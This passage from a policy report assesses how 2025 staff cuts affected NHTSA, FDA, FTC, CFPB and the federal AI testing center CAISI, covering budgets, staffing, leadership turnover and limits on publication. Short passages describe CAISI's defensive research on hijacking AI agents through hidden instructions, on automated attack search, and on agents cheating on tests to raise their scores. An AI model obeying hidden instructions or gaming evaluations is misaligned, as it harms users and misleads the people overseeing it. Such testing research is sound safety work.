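| Office of Technology Assessment | Whole office closed | No clear sign | 24 years until GAO's dedicated team |

People quickly notice delays and missing reports, as they would a failed payment system, but they usually discover bad judgments only if somebody counts the resulting injuries. Airlines can't hide a crash, and doctors report side effects to a central database, but nothing comparable exists for many harms from AI. If a model helped someone plan an attack, investigators might never learn which model was used or whether a better test would have caught the problem.

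The absence of a disaster since the 2025 departures is weak evidence that they did no harm. The FAA's approval of the 737 MAX would have been just as easy to defend in September 2018, a month before the first crash. But we would also expect a long period without a disaster if the departures didn't matter, and the Kansas City case is a reason to be wary of predicting permanent damage.

### When the technology changes within months

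ERS could take two years to rebuild because farm economics changes slowly. A study of crop insurance that came out in 2021 instead of 2020 was probably still useful. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so an agency that took two years to replace its testers would miss several generations of models. It could then test the latest model, but customers would already have been using the ones it missed.

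Rapid change also makes some losses easier to repair. Much of what a machine learning engineer knew about testing models in early 2024 is now out of date, and a recruit who worked on the newest models last month may be better at the job than the person who left. Long experience mattered more at ERS. But losses are easier to repair only in the parts of the work that change quickly. Viruses still grow the way they did in 2024, and the same statistical mistakes still make tests misleading, so rapid change in AI doesn't make it easier for an agency to replace its virologist or statistician.

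Regulators of AI will also find it harder to learn from their mistakes. The studies of drug safety compared hundreds of medicines over a decade or more and still reached conflicting conclusions. By the time anyone had collected that much evidence about AI models, most of the models would be obsolete. The 737 MAX was one design that stayed in service, so investigators could examine it in detail and regulators could ground every plane. A developer can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one after thousands of people have downloaded its weights, so a mistake in testing it before release may be impossible to undo.

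## What has happened to the regulators of AI in cars, medicine and consumer markets?

The regulators of cars (NHTSA), medical devices (FDA) and business practices (FTC) already have legal power over companies that sell or use AI products. So does the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders, payment apps and other financial companies.

FDA, NHTSA, the FTC and the CFPB all dismissed technical staff in early 2025, with different results. FDA soon recalled most of the device reviewers it had fired and has kept up its pace of work. NHTSA has lost about a quarter of its staff and opened fewer investigations in 2025, although it still takes action against robotaxi companies. There is little evidence about the effects at the FTC. At the CFPB, the loss of technologists explains little, because the bureau's new leaders had stopped its work on AI before firing the technologists.

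### NHTSA's automated vehicle office

At the start of 2025, NHTSA had about seven people assessing the safety of automated vehicles. It lost three of them in February, as Shakil reported for Reuters. DOGE made the cuts. Its leader, Elon Musk, also ran Tesla, one of the companies the office assessed. The dismissed employees did not think they had lost their jobs for examining driverless cars. But one engineer expected the cuts to damage the government's ability to understand "the safety case behind Tesla's vehicles," according to Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency*.

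Both articles relied on the same Washington Post report, so they don't confirm each other. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, later gave a consistent number, saying at a 2026 hearing that the office had just four people at one point in 2025, according to the committee. The reports are probably right, though Cantwell may also have relied on the Post report.

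NHTSA played down the losses at the time. A spokesman told Fortune (2025) that the agency had kept the positions critical to its mission, that the previous administration had expanded it by 30%, and that it was still much larger than four years earlier. The agency had 805 employees in fiscal 2024, up from 675 the year before.

That comparison was soon out of date. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* shows the equivalent of 782 full-time employees in fiscal 2025 and 590 in fiscal 2026. If the previous administration's 30% expansion ended at about 805 employees, it started at about 620, so NHTSA is now probably a little smaller than it was before the expansion.

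NHTSA has asked for 544 full-time equivalents in 2027. The total is lower than in 2026 because about 59 jobs in areas such as computing, procurement and human resources will move to its parent department, not because of another round of cuts. Counting people who joined during 2026 for a full year adds 13, so NHTSA seems to have planned some hiring in 2026, though not nearly enough to replace those who left. The budget lists staff by funding account, not by office, so it doesn't show whether the automated vehicle office has recovered.

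### Fewer investigations, but several robotaxi cases

NHTSA launched 41% fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024, according to Cantwell. In mid-2025 she had already told nominees for transportation posts that NHTSA had opened 25% fewer investigations so far that year than in the same period of President Trump's first term, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Cantwell opposed the cuts, so she had a reason to choose unflattering comparisons.

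A shortage of investigators could explain the decline. The February firings removed about one in 20 NHTSA employees, including several from the office that investigates defects, according to *Don't Throw Auto Safety in Reverse*, an article by the advocacy group Kids and Car Safety. The new administration may also have wanted fewer investigations. The comparison with Trump's first term makes this second explanation a little less likely, since he was president both times, but his second administration has been much keener to cut regulation.

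In 2025 NHTSA also amended the order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving and some driver assistance systems, according to the law firm Foley. The agency says the change simplifies reporting while still collecting the essential information. If the shorter reports leave out details that would have made an engineer suspicious, the number of investigations could fall without anyone deciding to open fewer.

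The effect of the cuts on NHTSA's speed is also hard to judge, because the agency was slow before it lost staff. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) examined how the agency looks for defects. NHTSA aimed to finish a preliminary investigation within 120 days and a full engineering analysis within a year, but 33 of the 35 investigations the auditors sampled from 2018 to 2021 missed their deadlines, according to Motor1's *Feds Fault NHTSA on Deadline Failures*. A late investigation in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the cuts caused the delay. Auditors would have to repeat the review with newer cases to find out whether the agency has become slower.

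The agency had a heavy workload while its staff was shrinking. In July 2025 it had 73 open investigations into possible defects, eight of them involving Tesla, Insurance Journal reported.

The February cuts don't seem to have protected Tesla, if that was their purpose. In August 2025 NHTSA began looking into Tesla's delays in reporting crashes, according to CBT News' *Jonathan Morrison confirmed to lead NHTSA*. In summer 2026 it opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without traditional driver controls, after the company started using it commercially in Austin, Texas. The agency is examining whether Tesla certified the car by deciding that some federal safety standards don't apply to it.

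Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, has also faced scrutiny. It recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway trips after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

These cases show that NHTSA is still willing to act against robotaxi companies, but they are weaker evidence of whether it can tell a safe driving system from a dangerous one. Anyone can see that a car shouldn't speed through a construction zone, and lawyers can handle much of a dispute about whether a standard applies. Finding a fault in driving software before it causes a visible problem takes much more technical knowledge.

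Researchers and companies have not agreed on how to assess the safety of automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison (2026), said in *SAE Government/Industry Meeting* that the agency has no standard for how competently an automated system must drive. A car that meets the existing standards for things like brakes and lights can therefore go on the road.

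### Rules for cars without drivers

Most of NHTSA's recent rule changes come from deliberate policy, not a lack of staff. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) explains that a 2025 executive order requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulatory one. The Transportation Department also wants more automated vehicles on the road, and NHTSA's budget request assigns its Office of Automation Safety to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to the technology.

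In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to stop requiring manual brake pedals in driverless vehicles, while keeping its braking performance requirements. It has proposed similar changes for gear shifting and windshield wipers, and plans more for mirrors, lighting and sun visors. It also agreed to let Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, put up to 2,500 vehicles into commercial service each year for two years, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles*.

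Repealing a rule takes staff, so these changes don't look like the work of an agency too short of people to act. They also aren't obviously bad for safety, since a driverless car doesn't need a mirror for a driver.

Technical research has also continued. In the second half of 2025, NHTSA published the last volume of a study on how existing standards apply to driverless vehicles and a study of what happens when sensors deteriorate, according to its report to Congress (NHTSA, 2026). It was also finishing some introductory research on the AI techniques used in automated driving. The report lists finished and continuing projects but not those the agency delayed or dropped, so we can't tell from it how much more a fully staffed agency would have done.

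The best test of NHTSA's expertise will be its planned standards for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Morrison told the Senate in July 2025 that the agency "cannot sit back and wait for problems to arise," as Reuters (2025) reported. A year later, Morrison said that NHTSA would draw up the standards, along with tests to measure the vehicles' performance, and that it aimed to finish before Trump's term ends in January 2029. But Morrison also said that a rule takes seven years on average from the start of research. NHTSA is putting $5 million into a three-year partnership with an affiliate of SAE, the engineers' professional body, to help develop the standards.

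NHTSA staff will still have to decide which situations the tests cover and how well a car must do to pass. If the agency misses its deadline, the shortage of specialists will be one possible reason, along with the ten-for-one order and the difficulty of the problem.

### FDA fires its device reviewers and calls them back

The FDA lost AI reviewers in February 2025 because they were recent hires. Over the Presidents' Day weekend, the administration fired more than 1,000 of the agency's employees, most of them on probation. Scott Whitaker, head of the medical device industry's trade association, heard that 230 to 240 of them came from the center that reviews devices, according to BioPharma Dive. Those fired included 17 people from the center's technology and innovation office, according to RAPS's *Firing of FDA probationary staff creates widespread uncertainty* (2025).

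The FDA had been building up its staff in AI and digital health, so firing recent hires hit those fields hard (Fortune, 2025). The firings also saved taxpayers less than they seemed to. Whitaker told reporters that fees from device companies paid at least part of the cost of many of these jobs and had allowed the FDA to hire AI experts (RAPS, 2025).

About a week later, FDA began to reverse the firings. RAPS's *FDA rehires some laid off staff* quotes an email that read, "Your termination letter is officially rescinded effective immediately." An industry source told MedTech Dive that the agency was asking back most or all of the device center's fired employees, and one employee said some people who worked on AI devices had returned. Fierce Biotech's *FDA works to reverse layoffs, rehire lost staff* reports that FDA also rehired two of the three people it had dismissed from its digital health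 office, along with reviewers of AI software for medical images.

The AI reviewers were therefore out of work for only about a week, though some of those FDA invited back may have declined. These accounts come mostly from employees and industry sources, and they don't include the number of AI specialists FDA had before the firings, so it is impossible to calculate what share it lost for good.

More people left the device center over the following year. A second round of firings in April 2025 hit mainly administrative, regulatory and communications staff, and many experienced employees retired early or took other jobs, according to MedTech Dive's *‘Cracks show’ as CDRH staff contend with heavy workloads*. The FDA as a whole lost about 21% of its workforce, or more than 4,400 people, between September 2024 and January 2026. The center usually publishes its headcount in its annual report but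 left it out of the 2025 report, and its parent department did not answer requests for the number.

### Steady review numbers and complaints about quality

So far, the center's main figures don't show a slowdown in device reviews. Experts had predicted in February 2025 that the firings would cause one, as RAPS's *Experts* reported. The center authorized 124 new devices in 2025, about as many as in 2024, and said in its annual report that it was on course to meet its targets for review times "despite resource challenges." It also kept up enforcement, sending 59 warning letters and posting 110 recall notices, more than the year before.

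These totals cover devices of every kind, so they could hide a slowdown in AI reviews. FDA keeps a separate public list of AI-enabled devices, and an analyst could compare each device's application and clearance dates. Even a steady pace would not show how carefully reviewers had checked the software.

Lawyers and consultants who work for device companies say that the quality of FDA's reviews has suffered. One told MedTech Dive that a client had discussed its analysis of an AI product's performance with FDA before applying, and that a year later the agency changed its mind about how well the product had to perform. Another said that new reviewers took over applications partway through and were more cautious than the people they replaced. A third complained that FDA's letters about problems with applications now explain less about how to fix them.

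Morgan Lewis' *Navigating Uncertainty in US FDA’s Center for Devices and Radiological Health* (2025) predicted that the strain might show in FDA's early advice to companies, the easiest work for the agency to neglect because no law requires it and no fee pays for it. After moving to Kansas City, the Economic Research Service made a similar choice about which work to neglect.

These are a few anecdotes from people whose clients want quick approvals. An AI product's performance target could also change for a good reason, such as new evidence that similar products fail in some hospitals. But a deregulatory administration is unlikely to have told reviewers to be more cautious, so turnover is the better explanation for the shifting advice, at least where new reviewers took over. In those cases, the harm would be that useful devices are delayed. If tired reviewers are also approving unsafe devices,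 it could take years to find out.

Replacing the people who left will be slow. A former head of one of the center's offices told MedTech Dive that a new device reviewer needs two to three years of training. FDA's parent department said it was hiring more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators across the agency. But the federal jobs site had only 13 FDA listings on March 25, 2026, though some may have covered many positions.

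### The FTC's technologists

The FTC has long struggled to recruit technologists, who help its lawyers understand how a company's product works. It had just nine when its top technologist, Erie Meyer, left in the early 2020s, according to Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants*. It later set up an Office of Technology, whose staff wrote *Building Tech Capacity in Law Enforcement Agencies* (2024), a guide to recruiting technologists.

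The FTC fired about a dozen people around the end of February 2025, including some from its technology office, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff* (2025). The firings also affected three other parts of the agency, so the office probably lost only a few people this way.

Far more employees chose to leave. The FTC offered them incentives to go in preparation for a smaller budget, and about 250 left in fiscal 2025, nearly twice the usual number (FTC Office of Inspector General, *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges*, 2026). The agency had probably employed about 1,300 people at its peak, so it lost almost a fifth of that number in a year, before counting new hires. More than 100 employees joined the deferred resignation program (Weingarten, *At what cost?*, 2026).

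The FTC division that enforces privacy law lost relatively few people. Four of its 48 full-time employees left between January and August 2025, according to *FTC's privacy division saw less reduction than average from Trump personnel cuts* (Hughes, 2025). If the FTC now brings fewer privacy cases about algorithms, a shortage of privacy lawyers is unlikely to be the main reason.

The FTC hired only three attorneys between the change of administration and the end of September 2025. By early 2026 it was hiring 15 more, along with ten paralegals and seven statisticians. The statisticians could help with cases about algorithms, for instance by testing whether a pricing or hiring tool treats groups of people differently. The inspector general mentions no plan to replace technologists.

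None of these figures measures how the departures affected cases involving AI, and a count of cases wouldn't either, because the number the FTC brings depends on more than its staff. Congress cut the agency's budget by about 10% for fiscal 2026 and told it to spend at least $10 million of the remainder on enforcing a new law that requires online platforms to quickly remove intimate images posted without consent. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of winning refunds for consumers in federal court, which makes some cases less worthwhile. Trump's December 2025 order on AI may also lead the agency to avoid some cases against developers.

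The agency agreed with the inspector general that planning its budget and staffing had become harder, and it does not claim to have all the resources it needs.

### The CFPB stopped work first

The CFPB began hiring technologists in 2022 and assigned them to investigations and routine examinations of financial companies. They checked how lenders used algorithms and looked for website designs that trick customers, according to *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra and Chief Technologist Erie Meyer*. Meyer had moved to the CFPB from the FTC. By early 2025 the team was looking into whether borrowers got a clear explanation when an AI tool made a decision about their mortgage or student loan payments.

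Trump fired Chopra at the start of February 2025. On February 10 Russell Vought, the White House budget director and the bureau's new acting head, told employees not to do any work and paused all investigations, according to *Agency Breakdown Consumer Financial Protection Bureau CFPB* (2026), a timeline by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group. Work on AI and personal finance had stopped by the next day, according to Axios' *What CFPB's gutting means for tech* (2025).

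The technologists kept their jobs until February 13, when the bureau fired 70 to 100 people on fixed-term contracts, according to NPR's *Up to 100 more workers are fired at CFPB*. Context reported that up to 20 technologists were among them. Nobody could give an exact number because the technologists were locked out of their accounts, but Meyer, who had resigned a week earlier, said all or very nearly all of them had been fired. The next day a judge temporarily blocked further firings.

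The bureau sent the same email to everyone on a fixed-term contract, most of whom Chopra had hired, according to American Banker's *Trump officials fire dozens of Chopra's hires at CFPB*. It does not seem to have singled out its technologists. FDA's AI reviewers had been similarly vulnerable to dismissal because they were still on probation.

The CFPB stopped investigating algorithms because its leaders ordered a halt to all investigations, and it would have done so even if every technologist had stayed. The White House called the bureau a "woke, weaponised arm of the bureaucracy," so it had reasons to stop the work that were unrelated to technical skill. The CFPB did not answer Context's questions about the firings.

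The firings matter more after such a pause than during it. A new director could lift a stop-work order in a day, but would then have to recruit a new team before the bureau could properly examine a lender's algorithm. That team would also lack the people who knew the old cases. These included several disputes with technology companies that were open at the time, among them an investigation into whether Meta used people's financial data for advertising.

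## Can the federal center that tests AI models do its job?

CAISI can test frontier models, and its staff have a strong reputation. But it has too few people for all the tasks the administration has given it, and it has no permanent director. In June 2026 the administration reportedly ordered it to stop publishing reports on the models it tests. The departures of 2025 may have weakened the center, though public figures don't show by how much. The center was also short of money before those departures. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

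### How many people work there?

The center probably has a few dozen employees. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives only a total for AI staff across NIST, who filled the equivalent of 67 full-time jobs in fiscal 2025. NIST expected 82 in 2026. The center's funding gives a better idea of its size. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has estimated what the center needs, and its assumptions imply a total cost of about $455,000 a year per employee, including computing and contracts. At that rate, the roughly $15 million available to the center in 2026 would pay for 33 people. The true number may be higher because other agencies and universities can lend it staff.

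The center's staff losses are harder to count. The reported February 2025 plan to dismiss NIST's probationary employees covered some of the center's staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report, mentions departures from the center but gives no number.

NIST as a whole seems to have protected its AI work. Between fiscal 2025 and 2026, it cut the authorized positions in its main research account from 2,675 to 2,450 but raised the number for AI from 81 to 93. Some of these positions may be vacant, and the new AI positions may not be at the center.

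Many people in Washington rate the remaining staff highly, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's research on alignment, or making models behave as intended. The staff's reputation is weak evidence of how well they test models, but few federal offices could recruit someone with Christiano's background.

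The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would add 34 positions to the center, roughly doubling its staff if the estimate of 33 is about right. Of the new positions, 29 are technical, including five scientists to evaluate models and two specialists in offensive hacking. NIST budgeted salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000 for them. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that it is hard to recruit evaluators who could easily earn more at a company. NIST was already asking its outside advisers in March how to recruit AI researchers faster.

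None of the new positions is for a biologist or a chemist, though two are for "physical scientists" and some people in the other positions may have the right training. The center gets much of its knowledge of biology and chemistry from other agencies through a task force it chairs, whose members include NIH, DOE and the NSA, according to slides from NIST (2026). NIH and DOE both lost many staff in 2025, so the center's AI tests for biological and chemical weapons risks could suffer from departures at those agencies even if nobody leaves the center.

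### Why reports of its budget differ

Reports of the center's budget range from $10 million to $28 million, mainly because they count different things.

The $10 million a year that Congress provides for the center is a maximum. The fiscal 2026 agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, sets aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, including "up to" $10 million for the center.

IFP reaches $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan that the center received for fiscal 2025 and 2026 together. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies update their technology. It was meant mainly for testing models and developing methods so that agencies could adopt AI safely, a narrower purpose than the center's current list of tasks. The center will probably have to repay at least part of it. The fund began requiring agencies to repay at least half of new investments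 in February 2024, and since May 2025 it has given priority to full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*.

So $15 million is the better estimate of what the center could spend in 2026, but it can count on $10 million afterwards. If Congress repeats its usual appropriation, the center's funds will fall by about a third when the loan runs out.

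The administration requested the $27 million for fiscal 2027, and Congress has not approved it. NIST describes it as an existing base of $11 million plus an increase of $16 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations.

In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gave the requested total as $28 million. The extra million is probably an inflation adjustment. NIST's budget adds $0.9 million for inflation to all its AI work before it adds the $16 million, and the June slides seem to assign both amounts to the center.

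### What all its tasks would cost

The center's tasks come mainly from Lutnick's 2025 announcement and the AI Action Plan, a White House strategy from July 2025. The plan names NIST in more than 25 recommendations. IFP estimated that the center would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of this work and $84 million to do all of it.

The estimate starts with the cost of one technical employee. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the government's standard pay scale for Washington in 2025. It multiplied this by 1.8, a ratio based on NIST's spending, to cover benefits and other internal costs, which brought the total to about $350,000. It estimated how many people each group of tasks would need from conversations with members of leading testing organizations and from staffing at similar institutions.

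IFP added roughly one support employee for every six to ten technical employees, and 10% for overhead. Contracts and grants add 10% to that total, and computing adds 8%. The table applies these rules with one support employee for every six others.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million |
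| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million |
| Support staff | $8.7 million |
| Overhead | $6.1 million |
| Contracts and grants | $6.7 million |
| Computing | $5.3 million |
| Total | About $79 million |

The first four items come to $52 million, enough for about 150 people. The total is about $5 million less than IFP's $84 million, which would require closer to one support employee for every four others. That difference is small given how heavily the estimate depends on the number of people each task needs.

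IFP's assumptions imply a cost of $455,000 per employee, which looks about right. NIST's request works out at $472,000 for each new position, although NIST plans to pay lower salaries and spend more on things like equipment and research contracts. The number of employees is much less certain. IFP argues for a larger center, and its estimate of 150 people is a judgment. Another analyst could reasonably estimate 100 or 200.

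Some of IFP's assumptions raise its estimate and others lower it. Its multiplier of 1.8 already includes NIST's internal operating costs, so the extra 10% for overhead may count some of them twice. But IFP also expects most tests to run for many years before they need major updates, freeing engineers for other work. That seems optimistic when developers release new models every few months. IFP also assumes that DOE and the Department of Homeland Security would share the work of developing tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If those agencies no longer had enough specialists to spare, the center would have to hire more of its own.

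With $26 million, the center could run its core tests on new American and foreign models, write basic standards and meet with outside groups twice a year. It would do little to help intelligence agencies decide what to look for in foreign AI projects, or to set up a planned network for companies to warn one another about AI-enabled attacks. With $84 million, it could do both and test models more often.

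The administration's request of $27 million is therefore close to what IFP considers the minimum. IFP points out that the administration prepared the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, both of which were much better at hacking than earlier models.

IFP also suggests that the Commerce Department could move money to the center from elsewhere in NIST without waiting for Congress. The 2027 request already favors AI, the only NIST program that would grow. Biotechnology research would lose 35% of its budget, though none of its positions. A center that tests models for bioweapons risks may want advice from NIST's biologists, so taking more money from their research could hurt the center's own work.

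### What Congress has done

Many members of Congress support the center, but they haven't yet given it more money. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill, which would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

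Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, not far above IFP's estimate for the full program. He offered another to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. He withdrew both, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers. Transformer's sources instead attributed the lower amount to a House rule that prevented the committee from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriators, which was then $20 million. Both explanations may be true. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the larger sum.

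The bill would make it harder for a future administration to close the center, which is not currently established by statute. That might also help with hiring, since people are less likely to leave a company for an office that might close. The bill would require a study of whether to move the center out of NIST and give it more authority. Some lawmakers have discussed putting it in another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety.

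A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorize $100 million and give the center a role in licensing outside auditors. Transformer reports that the draft has little chance in this Congress because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state AI laws.

Other lawmakers would give the main job to a different agency. On November 10, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill that would require reviews of powerful models before developers release them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the Commerce Department would write the rules but the NSA would review the models. The bill would give the government much more power to hold back a dangerous model, but it could make the center less important.

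Congress has not yet decided the 2027 appropriation, although the fiscal year began in October. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill 32 to 28, according to the University of Washington's *CJS Bill Clears House Appropriations Committee*. The bill would cut NIST's laboratory funding by 14% from 2026, about as much as the administration proposed, so a larger center would probably mean less money for other NIST research. In late November, Congress still had to agree on spending totals before a shutdown deadline, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*.

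### What the center has produced

Most of the center's work is confidential. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but had published only a few. According to NIST's slides, its agreements with developers give staff access to models before and after release. Developers also waive their usual terms of service so that staff can try to break the models' safeguards, and the center privately reports its findings to them. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the latest agreements also allow tests in classified facilities.

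The center's public research suggests that it can design good tests as well as run existing ones. Some of this work concerns AI agents, models that can take actions such as sending emails. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. To study this, the center's staff built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They published their first results in January 2025.

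They later built a system that automatically tries many attacks, keeps the ones that work best and varies them, which shows how much effort it takes to break each model. Standard tests often make models look safer than they are, because real attackers change their methods when one fails. The center found Chinese models much easier to hijack than American ones. Its staff also published research on how agents cheat on tests to get higher scores. Such cheating could easily mislead an agency that bought a ready-made test and looked only at the final score.

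The center's assessments of Chinese models are its best-known work. It published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. In the first, the center reported security weaknesses. It also found that DeepSeek's models advanced Chinese government narratives. In July 2026, the center and the UK AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

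The center can write publicly about Chinese models more easily than about American ones. American developers give it early access voluntarily and expect it to keep the results private, so it could lose that access by publishing an embarrassing finding. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open models, so the center can test them without the company's cooperation. The public record is therefore a poor guide to how well the center tests unreleased American models, which is probably its most important work.

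The center also writes guidance for other testers. By March 2026 it had published draft guidelines on automated tests, as well as documents on using statistics in evaluations and on monitoring models after release. A request for advice on securing AI agents drew about 400 responses.

### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center, then replaced him within days. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. AP also reports that he was hired and then fired. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's account, which is that it picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. An official said only that the department had decided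 to move in a different direction.

The department could reasonably have objected that Burns, a recent Anthropic employee, might have a conflict of interest in overseeing tests of models from Anthropic and its competitors. It did not give that reason, and it could have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic. The center lost a director who had done research at two of the companies whose models it tests.

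The new director, Chris Fall, had run DOE's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. That is possible, but the department didn't mention this in April when it announced Fall as the center's "next Director". A House Democrat claimed in a letter that the White House forced him out, and the public evidence doesn't show which account is right.

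Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has been acting director since then. He had become director of NIST only three weeks earlier and still has that job. In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but AP reported on November 8 that the post was still open.

These changes probably harmed the testing less than a similar loss of engineers would have. Transformer's sources said the staff had kept testing and doing research. A director matters more for defending the center's budget, recruiting well-known researchers and persuading a cabinet secretary to read its findings. Raman can do some of this, but also has to run the rest of NIST.

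### Has it stopped publishing?

In June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing its reports on models, according to Transformer. That month Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House about the reported order in a letter that cites a June 9 Wall Street Journal article (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The Commerce Department had already removed a description of some of the center's testing agreements from its website in May, without explaining why.

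The center has published some of its work since the order, so AP's November statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. Its assessment of Kimi K3, which appeared on NIST's website in July, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop tools for cyberattacks or carry out offensive operations. On November 24, after AP's report, the center released draft guidance on methods for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" here means how much more people can do with a model's help than without it, which the hypothetical virus trial with 40 volunteers would measure.

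The center has almost stopped publishing reports on individual models but still publishes some guidance on methods. The Kimi K3 assessment is the known exception, possibly because a foreign government helped write it or because it dealt with a Chinese model. Even this assessment seems to have left out Chinese propaganda and censorship, which the center used to cover. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in an August letter that the center's latest evaluations no longer included findings on the subject. He pointed out that the AI Action Plan calls for the center to study it and publish the results "as appropriate" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

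The administration may have had a good reason for secrecy. A detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers do the same. The June executive order also set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, and an agency can't publish classified results. Budd accepted that the NSA should have a role in testing but asked the administration to let the center publish whenever possible, because developers and other researchers learn from its work. Businesses can also use its reports to avoid unsafe models.

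Budd's position seems right for most of the center's reports. The center can report that a model's safeguards failed without giving the details of the attack, as in the Kimi K3 assessment. Reports on censorship pose even less of a security risk. Publication is also one of the few ways the center can put pressure on a developer, since it can't order one to fix anything.

The order also conflicts with the administration's own budget request. NIST's target for 2027 is eight published reports on frontier models if Congress grants the increase and four if it does not. The center could do all the testing and still miss either target if it isn't allowed to publish.

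### The UK does more with more

The UK's AI Security Institute is the closest equivalent to CAISI, and it is much larger. Transformer reports that the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. AP puts the institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's. The ratios differ largely because Transformer uses a budget of $15 million for CAISI and AP uses $10 million. Both imply that the UK spends between $80 million and $90 million a year, about what IFP thinks CAISI needs for its full program.

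Based on these ratios, the UK institute also appears to spend up to twice as much per employee as the American center. It may pay higher salaries, or spend more on computing and outside research. The American center might therefore still be less productive than the UK institute if it tripled its staff but had no more money for computers and contracts.

IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK as a share of total government spending. That is a poor target because testing a model costs about the same whether the government doing it is large or small. It is better to compare the tests each organization can run.

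The UK institute is clearly ahead of the American center on published findings. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that the center found. The developers decide what to include in these documents, and the center shares its results with them in confidence, so it may have found problems without being credited. But if its staff had made many important discoveries, at least one developer would probably have mentioned some of them.

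The UK institute cannot force developers to fix their models either. Its influence comes partly from its place in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The American center also works with security agencies through its task force, but officials seem less likely to act on what it tells them. Transformer reports that the center's tests appear to have had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision to restrict Anthropic's models in June.

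### Would it help to be closer to the White House?

In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarized a report by The Information, a technology news site. The three would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

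In November, AP published a slightly different account from two former officials, who said people at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This might be the same plan or a looser version of it, and neither report shows that anyone has moved.

AP reports that some people think the change could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Kratsios has already told Congress that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources," and Congress may be more likely to grant a request from the White House than one from an office inside NIST. The center's staff might also have more say in decisions. Transformer describes the June restrictions as the outcome of a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders. When decisions are made this way, a few testers who work near the advisers may have more influence than a good report from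 NIST.

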